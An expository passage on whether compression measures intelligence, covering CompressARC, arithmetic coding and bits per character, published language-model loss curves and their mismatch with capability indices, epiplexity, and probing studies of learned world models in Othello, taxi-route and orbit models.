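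David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that a machine should have to pass Turing's test and also have a compressed representation of the subject matter. Block's lookup table of conversations would fail the second requirement. But in a universe like ours, any machine that passes a long, unrestricted test must already use a method much more compact than such a table. The extra requirement matters more for short tests and narrow subjects, where a table can fit in memory.

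Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. An imaginary machine is enough to show that, so his objection does not depend on whether anyone could build one. Dowe and Hájek can agree, since they also consider how the machine works. They add that the table's size disqualifies the machine from being intelligent, or is at least a sign of what does.

Compression can only be a sign of intelligence. Suppose we fill in the whole table using a short program that simulates an intelligent person. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is now small, because the program and a loop over all possible questions reproduce it, just as one line reproduces the modulo-113 table. Yet the machine still looks up its answers exactly as before. The compression requirement therefore has to apply to the rules the machine actually uses, which is what structural compactness means. Even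 then, the requirement excludes the table because we have decided that intelligence requires compactness. A critic who thinks the table lacks intelligence because it does no reasoning would also think a small table lacks intelligence.

### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He distinguishes it from a high level of skill, which programmers can produce with hand-written rules or unlimited practice. By this definition, if two programs play a game equally well, one that needed ten practice games is more intelligent than one that needed ten million. He also objects that the shortest account of past data may leave out details that were useless then but become important when circumstances change.

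This applies to the Hutter Prize, whose rules let contestants tune a program to a single file, enwik9. Some of the intelligence in a winning entry may belong to its engineers, as it did with Block's table.

Compressionists can reply that when a program learns while it compresses, total code length already penalises slow learning, because each mistake adds bits before the program can learn from it. A program that learns the rule for modular addition after 500 entries will have used about 3,400 bits on them, while one that needs 5,000 entries will have used about 34,000. The total also includes the program's own length, which accounts for its prior knowledge. Tufazip, for example, starts with 4.33 megabytes of trained weights, which count towards its total, and its larger network keeps learning as it goes through the file. The decompressor repeats the same learning, so the final weights never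 have to be stored.

The reply resolves the complaint about unlimited practice, at least for data inside the file, but not the complaint about changed circumstances, because the score covers a single fixed sequence. A compressionist could include new tasks in that sequence, but someone would have to choose them, and that choice would largely determine what counts as intelligence.

### CompressARC

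Chollet designed his own test, ARC-AGI-1, made up of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some hidden change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. For instance, every object might move one square to the right. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve these puzzles by compression alone. Their system, CompressARC, starts with a fresh network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and trains it only on that puzzle.

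The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training adjusts its weights, and the distribution from which it draws the random numbers, to make

L = KL + cross-entropy

as small as possible. The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to correct the network's version of the known grids. The KL term is the number of bits needed to specify the random input, compared with drawing it from a standard bell curve. The missing answer does not count towards L, so the system can fill it in however it likes. Liao and Gu expect the shortest description of the known grids to give the right answer as well.

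In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes by position, with red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left. After 50 training steps the network had copied the lines between the boxes, and after 350 it coloured the outer boxes correctly. By the end of training, only four of the 18 parts of the input still carried information. They recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is most of what a person would write down as the rule. In some other runs, training removed one of these four parts, and the system then usually failed.

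CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75%. Minimising description length probably accounts for only part of that difference, because Liao and Gu also designed their network for these puzzles, using the training puzzles as a guide. The network treats a puzzle the same way when its grids are rotated or reflected or its colours are swapped, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one square.

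CompressARC also minimises only part of the description length, because it treats the number of bits needed for the weights as a constant. At 16 bits each, its 76,000 weights take 1.2 million bits. Eight grids of the largest permitted size, 30 by 30 squares in ten colours, take only about 24,000 bits as a plain list. The network and its input together are therefore far longer than the puzzle they describe, but the experiment is still good evidence that pressure to use less information can lead a network to a rule.

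Systems with much more training score far higher on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, on a different set of puzzles from the one used to test CompressARC, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later. Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions of the test.

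## Scoring language models by how well they compress text

CompressARC learns each puzzle from scratch, so compressing and learning happen together. Researchers usually test a language model after training, by measuring how well its predictions compress new text. AI companies now publish this score as a sign of how capable their models are.

### From probabilities to a file

A language model outputs probabilities. Arithmetic coding uses them to compress text by giving every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, with longer intervals for more likely texts.

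Suppose a toy model that treats each word as one token is used to encode "cats chase mice". For the first word, it gives "birds" a probability of 0.25, "cats" 0.5 and "dogs" 0.25. With the words in alphabetical order, "cats" gets the stretch from 0.25 to 0.75. The coder keeps that stretch and divides it using the model's probabilities for the next word, which are 0.4 for "chase", 0.4 for "eat" and 0.2 for "sleep", so "chase" gets the first 40% of the stretch. After "cats chase", the model gives "birds" 0.3, "mice" 0.6 and "string" 0.1, and the coder divides the stretch for "chase" in those proportions.

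| Token | Probability | Stretch that remains | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.00 bits |
| chase | 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 1.32 bits |
| mice | 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.43 | 0.74 bits |

The last stretch is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 wide, which is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The coder now needs a binary fraction inside this stretch. The bits 0101 stand for all numbers from 0.3125 to 0.375, which lie inside it, so the compressed file is 0101. The decoder runs the same model. It finds that these numbers fall in the stretch for "cats", writes "cats", uses the model to predict what might follow, and repeats these steps until it reaches a special end token.

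The three log losses add up to 3.06 bits, and the file has four. A stretch of width P always contains a complete binary stretch more than a quarter as wide, so the file needs fewer than two bits more than −log₂ P, which is the sum of the log losses. This limit applies to the whole file, however long it is. For a text of a million tokens at about one bit each, two extra bits make no practical difference, so researchers rarely write the file and simply add up the losses.

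### Bits per character

The average loss per token can mislead when two models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and needs 2.8 bits for each, or 700 bits in total. Another uses longer tokens, so it has only 200 of them and needs 3.4 bits for each, or 680 bits. The second model has the higher loss per token but makes the shorter file. Dividing the totals by the number of characters puts the models in the right order, at 0.70 and 0.68 bits per character:

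bits per character = bits per token × number of tokens / number of characters.

Some researchers divide by bytes instead, since a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Either way, both models have to be scored on the same text and be able to use the same amount of preceding text, because a model that sees more of it can usually predict the next word better.

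### Pictures, sound and the size of the model

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding to compress data with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, the standard format for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, the standard format for audio, compressed the recordings to 30.3%.

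Chinchilla received the photographs in pieces of 2,048 bytes and could adjust its predictions to patterns it found earlier in the same piece, for example that neighbouring points tend to be about equally bright. The result is good evidence that training on text produces a general ability to pick up patterns in sequences. But a code can shorten a photograph considerably without representing any object in it, so the result is weak evidence that the model understood anything about pictures.

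Delétang and colleagues also included the model's own size in the compressed total. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and each of their data sets was about one gigabyte, so the total was about 140 times the size of the uncompressed data. Chinchilla compresses pictures to a smaller size than PNG does, and the difference is about 15% of their original size. It would therefore have to compress more than 900 gigabytes of pictures to make up for its own length. Storing every parameter in full is not the best way to count a network's bits, but Chinchilla's result clearly concerns L(D|H) alone.

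### From a compressor back to a predictor

Delétang and colleagues turned a file compressor into their crude generator by measuring the compressed file's length with each possible continuation and treating continuations that gave shorter files as more likely. The predictions were much worse than a language model's. We should expect this because of the theorem Pass proved about order-preserving compressors.

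The toy example above preserves order. "Cats chase string" comes after "cats chase mice" in the dictionary, and its code, 0111000, also comes after 0101. Arithmetic coding always has this property because it places texts along the line in order. This establishes one half of the theorem. The theorem's gap of 2 comes from the two bits that arithmetic coding can add to a file.

An order-preserving compressor can also be used to predict text, by feeding random bits to its decompressor. If a text has a code of L bits, the random bits begin with that code with probability 2^(−L), so the decompressor produces the text with at least that probability. This defines a probability for every text, and the resulting loss is never larger than the code length. To predict the next word after "cats chase", we need to know what share of all random strings produce texts that begin with those words. There are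 far too many strings to try them all, but because the compressor preserves order, these strings lie in one block, and a program can find each end of the block by repeatedly halving the search range. With strings of 1,000 bits, each end takes about 1,000 steps instead of 2^1,000.

An ordinary file compressor can scatter these strings anywhere, so there is no block to find. If one-way functions exist, any efficient predictor's extra loss can then grow at least in proportion to the text's length, even when the compressor is perfect.

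The theorem shows that log loss and compressed file size are interchangeable measures of a language model. It covers only the model's predictions, so it can't show whether they come from a few rules or from an enormous number of special cases.

### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better are also more capable. They evaluated about 30 public language models from different organisations on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematical reasoning. For each area, they also measured the models' bits per character on a matching kind of text: web pages, Python code or mathematics papers. They used recent text, which the models were less likely to have seen in training.

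In each area the average benchmark score rose almost linearly as the bits per character fell, with a correlation of around −0.95, which means that a linear fit accounted for about 90% of the variance in scores. Models with more parameters and more training data tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. Still, the models differed in maker and design, and a measure that picked up only trivial regularities would be unlikely to rank them so accurately.

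The study used base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They have gone through pretraining, the long first stage of training, but not the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems.

### OpenAI's loss figures

AI companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, "training a compressor" on a very large collection of text. On this view, anyone who wants to follow progress in AI should follow progress in compression.

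OpenAI reports log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the log loss with natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token | Perplexity | File for a million tokens |
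|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.7 | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.5 | 164 kilobytes |
| A model producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.1 | 137 kilobytes |

The drop from GPT-4 to the last model makes the file only about a sixth shorter, although GPT-4 was a chatbot that often got school mathematics wrong and the last model is a system that solves open problems. The drop looks small partly because some of the loss can never be removed. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason, and even a perfect predictor needs a bit to encode the choice. If the unavoidable part were 0.5, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss, but nobody knows the real figure. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when he saw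 the chart.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years, and at the later rate it takes less than one. The later rate can't last long, because log-perplexity would reach zero in under five years.

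Other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw suggests that the break occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it into the future would be a mistake.

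OpenAI published the figures partly to propose a safety measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, in which each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Loss has one clear advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit, because a better training method lowers the loss even if computing power stays the same.

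### One company's code

All 13 measurements come from one set of held-out data, taken from OpenAI's own codebase. A codebase has its own conventions, such as how its programmers name functions. A later model may have trained on more files that follow the same conventions, which would let it compress the held-out files into fewer bits without being better at programming in general. The set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges.

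The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One of his reasons is that recent models train on more code than earlier ones did, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the chart does not correct for the change. If the new tokeniser divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would look worse, scoring 0.96 instead of 0.91. A real improvement of the same size would look like no improvement, and the line before 2026 would be flatter than it should be. Reporting bits per character would remove this doubt.

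Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artifact of OpenAI's test data. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the levels of their curves are not comparable.

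### Ability that does not show up in the loss

On the chart, OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% on the ARC-AGI-1 test, where models of GPT-4's generation had solved only a few per cent of the puzzles. This discrepancy is much harder to explain than the chart's recent break, and it shows that loss does not measure everything that makes a model capable.

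Most of the gain came from post-training, the stages after pretraining, and above all from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Kaplan points out that the loss, which is a property of the base model, does not depend on reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on capability measures but barely changed the loss.

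In this way, models learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Small differences in reliability then compound. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time solves the problem 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.99% of the time solves it 90% of the time. Their losses differ by only 0.0013 bits per step. A model that has learned to check its work and go back to fix mistakes can do better still, without getting better at predicting anyone else's text.

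Loss and accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. A model that gives the right token a probability of 90% nine times out of ten and 0.01% the tenth time has an average loss of 1.47 bits. A second model that always gives the right token 40% and some wrong token 45% has a lower loss, 1.32 bits, although its best guess is wrong every time. The first model's loss is higher because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Whether this is a fault depends on whether we want to measure how often a model is right or how well its probabilities reflect its chance of being wrong.

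Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of models' progress is not reflected in their loss. He used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model in a way that does not depend on the tokeniser. He then used this loss and the release date to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Together they accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the best open models' yearly improvement of 13.3 points. That share is quite uncertain, with a range from 35% to 75%.

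Ivanov's result is useful because it accounts for loss and still shows a large effect of time. It also answers one of Ord's worries, at least for open models, since it hardly mattered whether the test text was code, web pages or something else. If loss were limited, the result implies that companies could keep improving their models at roughly half speed without crossing the limit. That assumes the trend holds for closed models and for companies that put all their effort into post-training because they can't improve anything else.

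### Two accelerations at different times

At OpenAI, loss and ability did not start improving faster at the same time, as they should have if loss were a good guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines on four measures of capability. Three of the measures, including the ECI, sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and progress was roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models than among others. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time. When the loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, there was no corresponding break in the ECI or in the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar index used for METR's own evaluations in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

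*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, looks at each company separately. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The obvious explanation is that the two companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. This fits the view that post-training produced the jumps in ability, although the data for each company are sparse.

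On 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR published a research note on the mismatch. As Techkoll summarises it, they think two differences between models matter for benchmarks. One is how well the base model predicts, which the loss measures. The other is how well a model uses additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of reasoning. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let a model write as much as is useful, so its score can rise from either source, and progress in one can hide a change of pace in the other.

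The note is an early research update that went through less review than METR's reports, and it offers this only as a possible explanation. One of Epoch AI's findings supports it indirectly. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up in 2024. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so models that had learned to make good use of long attempts would gain less there. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could easily have missed a change. A more direct check would be to make models answer immediately, without reasoning. If the note is right, their scores should then follow the loss, with slow progress until early 2026 and a break from that trend afterwards.

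### Systems with tools

Current AI systems also search documents, run programs and check their results, none of which affects the loss of the base model. *Agentic System as Compressor* extends code length to cover them. A sender and a receiver share a model, its tools and the program that connects them, and *Agentic System as Compressor* counts how many further bits the receiver needs to reproduce some target. The value of a component g is the average saving from adding it:

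Δ(g) = L(without g) − L(with g).

| Target | Component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text with each line reversed | A tool that reverses lines | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte |
| Chess games | A list of the legal moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move |
| Hidden parts of a protein | A related protein as a template | 200.65 per protein | 116.80 per protein |
| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer |

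In the chess experiment, the coder removed every continuation that was not a legal move and scaled up the probabilities of the rest. This saved 3.283 bits, which means the language model had typically given the legal moves a combined probability of only about a tenth. In the question experiment, relevant documents shortened the encoded answer for all 100 questions. Irrelevant documents saved 2.95 bits on average but lengthened the encoded answer for 24 questions, presumably because they led the model towards a wrong answer.

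Measuring in bits can show progress that success rates miss. If a component raises the chance of success from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10), the system still fails almost every time, but it needs 90 fewer bits. This advantage can disappear when success is common. In another experiment, the receiver had to produce any protein that passed the same tests as the original. Telling the system which required features were missing raised its success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average code length from 402.99 bits to 27.58. Under this scheme, a success takes only a few bits, while a failure takes more than 1,000 because the original protein must be encoded exactly, so the drop in code length mostly reflects the higher success rate.

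The score also depends on what counts as reproducing the target and on how hard the sender searches. In a test on short children's stories, the receiver only had to produce a version that a second model accepted as equivalent. The sender transmitted a summary and the number of a random seed with which the receiver's model turned the summary into an acceptable story. Encoding the exact words took 445.5 bits. The average fell to 292.1 bits with one attempt at a summary and to 127.5 bits with 64 attempts. The code length rose again when the second model judged events and endings more strictly.

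None of these totals includes the shared system. Leaving it out is harmless for the tool that reverses lines, which could be written in a line or two of code. But a retriever whose documents included the test answers would bring the code length close to zero.

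## Good prediction without a compact model of the source

Including a retriever's own size in the description length would reveal that the retriever had stored the test answers, but even the complete total doesn't separate structure from noise. A million coin tosses contain nothing to understand, yet they take as many bits as a million-character textbook compressed to one bit per character.

The two descriptions divide their bits differently between L(H) and L(D|H). For the coin tosses, the rule is just "a fair coin", and nearly all the bits encode the outcomes. For the textbook, many more bits would describe regularities of the language and the subject.

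### Sophistication, logical depth and epiplexity

To count only the structured part of a string, Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication in 1988, and Paul Vitányi later developed it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version. Take a set S that contains the string x, and suppose that x is a typical member of it, so that picking x out of S takes almost as many bits as picking out any other member. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest such set:

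soph(x) = min{K(S) : K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c},

where |S| is the number of strings in S and c is a small allowance. A million coin tosses are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which takes only a few bits to describe, so their sophistication is low. For 01 repeated 500,000 times, S can contain that string alone, and its complexity is low as well. The same is true of anything that a short program prints, however long the program runs.

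Highly sophisticated strings exist, but Chaitin's limit on proofs about program length also applies to proofs about sophistication. On typical machines, no proof can show that a particular string has a sophistication above a few thousand bits.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, also from 1988, measures running time instead. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, where s is again a small allowance. A million coin tosses are shallow, because a program that contains them is close to the shortest and finishes quickly. The repeating string is shallow too. The output of a short, slow program is deep if no program of about the same length prints it faster. Depth measures how much computation it takes to produce a string from a program of nearly minimal length, but a deep string may look like noise to anyone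 who cannot repeat that computation.

Finzi and colleagues include the observer in the definition. Let X be a source of data and T a limit on running time. Among all the programs P that can calculate the data's probabilities within the limit, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E stands for the average over the source's data. The epiplexity of X is the length of this program, and its time-bounded entropy is the second term. This is the MDL principle with a time limit.

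| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million coin tosses | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 01 repeated 500,000 times | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Output of a short, slow program | Low | Low | High | Depends on the time limit and on whether there are shortcuts |

An observer with enough time can run the slow program, so the epiplexity for that observer is at most about the program's length. An observer with less time has to rely on whatever regularities it can still detect, and there may be none. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though its Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's Kt are both low.

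Another experiment used three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. Language models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they soon predicted it almost perfectly, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, their loss kept falling as they used more computing power, which indicates high epiplexity.

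Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn for an observer with a given time limit, and a particular model may have learned it well or badly. High epiplexity does not mean that a model has found a compact rule. A model that cannot apply rule 54 directly within its time limit learns a larger set of regularities instead, whereas an observer who could apply the rule would need little more than its 8 bits.

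A model can also acquire more structure when it predicts less well. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the position is much harder than working out the position from the moves. With the position first, the models had a higher loss but acquired more structure. Finzi and colleagues point out that more structure is not always more useful. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on this work, found that how well an observer can predict a representation may not match how well a later learner can use it.

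### The board inside an Othello model

To find out what structure a model has learned, researchers train it on data from a source they know completely, such as the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A list of moves records only the squares played, not the colour of the disc on each square later in the game.

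In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next move from such lists alone. They trained a probe, a small separate predictor, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal states, and the probe was usually right. A probe can pick up information the model never uses, so they also edited the internal states to represent a different board. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board.

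This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of the source's hidden state. It doesn't show whether the model computes the board state with one general rule about flipping discs or with many special rules for particular positions.

### A street map from taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that checking whether a model predicts a legal next move is too easy a test. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board. If the players choose at random among the open columns, this model would also compress the games well, using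 only about 1% more bits than a model that counts the discs in each column.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed tests that cover more than the next token, and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as north or south-west. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set used the shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points. Another used the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third used random walks.

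The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model that tracks its position should accept the same continuations after both. The detour test sometimes replaces the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, and the model must then find another route to the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
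|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | nearly 100% | 5% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time but handled detours very poorly. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk model's routes. The result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors alone don't explain these flaws.

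Two of Li's Othello models had performed similarly on the earlier tests but differed on these. The model trained on randomly generated games did well, while the one trained on championship games failed as soon as unusual moves took the game off its expected course. In both settings, models trained on varied data with no strategy behind it did better than models trained on data from competent drivers or players.

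In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal states and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from these states with at least 90% accuracy. The model also used this information. When they edited the states to move the taxi to another intersection, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test cases. Without the edit, it chose that turn in none of them. A separate mechanism, which they call a goal compass, represented the direction of the destination.

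They trace the model's mistakes to overlap between the patterns that represent the intersections. When the signal for the true position is weak, the model can act as if the taxi were somewhere else and choose a turn that does not exist. This happens mainly when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such positions make up only 0.1% of those on routes like the ones in training, but 5.4% of those in the map-drawing test.

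Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test, and in every pair the model had represented the correct shared intersection after both routes. So a failure on this test does not show that the map is missing. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the compression score from 52% to 69% and success with detours from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so a weak position signal may not fully explain them.

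In the two models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections by the same method, although both models had a working goal compass. Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the right intersection at over 90% of positions in these models, so the result depends partly on the method used to read the map. Still, the models' performance collapsed under detours, which suggests that the goal's direction and some local knowledge were enough to predict the training routes.

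Making the models larger would not necessarily help. A random-walk model with layers about a quarter as wide handled detours better than the large one, succeeding 77.5% of the time. The training objective can also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) compares taxi models trained with four objectives. All four scored 100% for legal next turns, but they differed in their compression scores and in how compact their internal states were. The model that was also trained to predict its own next internal state had the most compact states.

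### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to finding the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, including in solar systems it had not seen.

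They then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that a model that already represented masses and distances should need only a few examples. After training on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model still gave poor answers for the rest.

On a larger set of systems, they searched for the formula that best matched the model's answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the model's answers gave five different formulas, three of which left out distance. The task was feasible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

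Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started training with its own random list of numbers. The model had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

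Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the networks robust. What these networks represented depended on how many earlier positions they were given. A linear probe recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly from the network given 100 positions, and the forces almost exactly from the network given two. In each case, it recovered the other quantity less well. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

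Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-based network as a mere curve-fitter that might fail outside its training data. But Kepler's laws are the standard example of understanding as compression, and an ellipse summarises a whole orbit in a few numbers. A network can therefore have a compact model of its data and still fail a test for forces. This does not show that the original network had such a model, since Liu and colleagues used different networks and a simpler set of orbits. It does show that the test was for one particular compact model, and that better prediction need not favour the model a physicist would consider deeper.

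Vafa and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a model may group together boards that allow the same next moves. They tested this on Othello, where more than 99% of their models' preferred moves were legal. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They also cite an analysis that found a "bag of heuristics" in an Othello model's calculations, rather than one coherent procedure.

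However, they also found that a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that learned this task from scratch. Its knowledge of the board was incomplete, but much of it carried over to a new task.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. This grouping helps the model because confusing two such intersections usually still leads to a legal turn. For the same reason, counting legal moves can overstate how well a model knows its position.

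### One picture from two networks

The taxi and orbit models made some mistakes, so reducing their loss further might eventually have led them to the right structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the loss cannot be reduced further. It compares two networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour. Both draw essentially the same picture of a skull.

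One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the software generated variations. The other had the same layout but started with random weights and was trained to reproduce the finished picture by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. Because the input is just a point, an image can show everything a neuron does.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's representation is a patchwork, with symmetry appearing only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can alter the width of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

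The picture covers every possible input, so no test of the outputs could distinguish the two networks. They are a real counterpart to the list and the rule for the modulo-113 table, except that Kumar and colleagues did not count the bits needed to describe each network, and both have the same number of weights. The images show that the evolved network uses the same information for both sides of the face, which makes it plausible that it has a shorter description but does not prove it.

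The comparison also favours the evolved network, because people kept the skull after that network happened to draw it, while the trained network had to match a picture chosen in advance. The paper examines only three pictures closely, so it shows that two networks can behave identically but be organised very differently, not how common this is.

Kumar and colleagues argue that large language models may have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. They conclude that the model used different procedures for different objects. They also say that a later model could stop making such mistakes and still have separate procedures, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute by testing behaviour.

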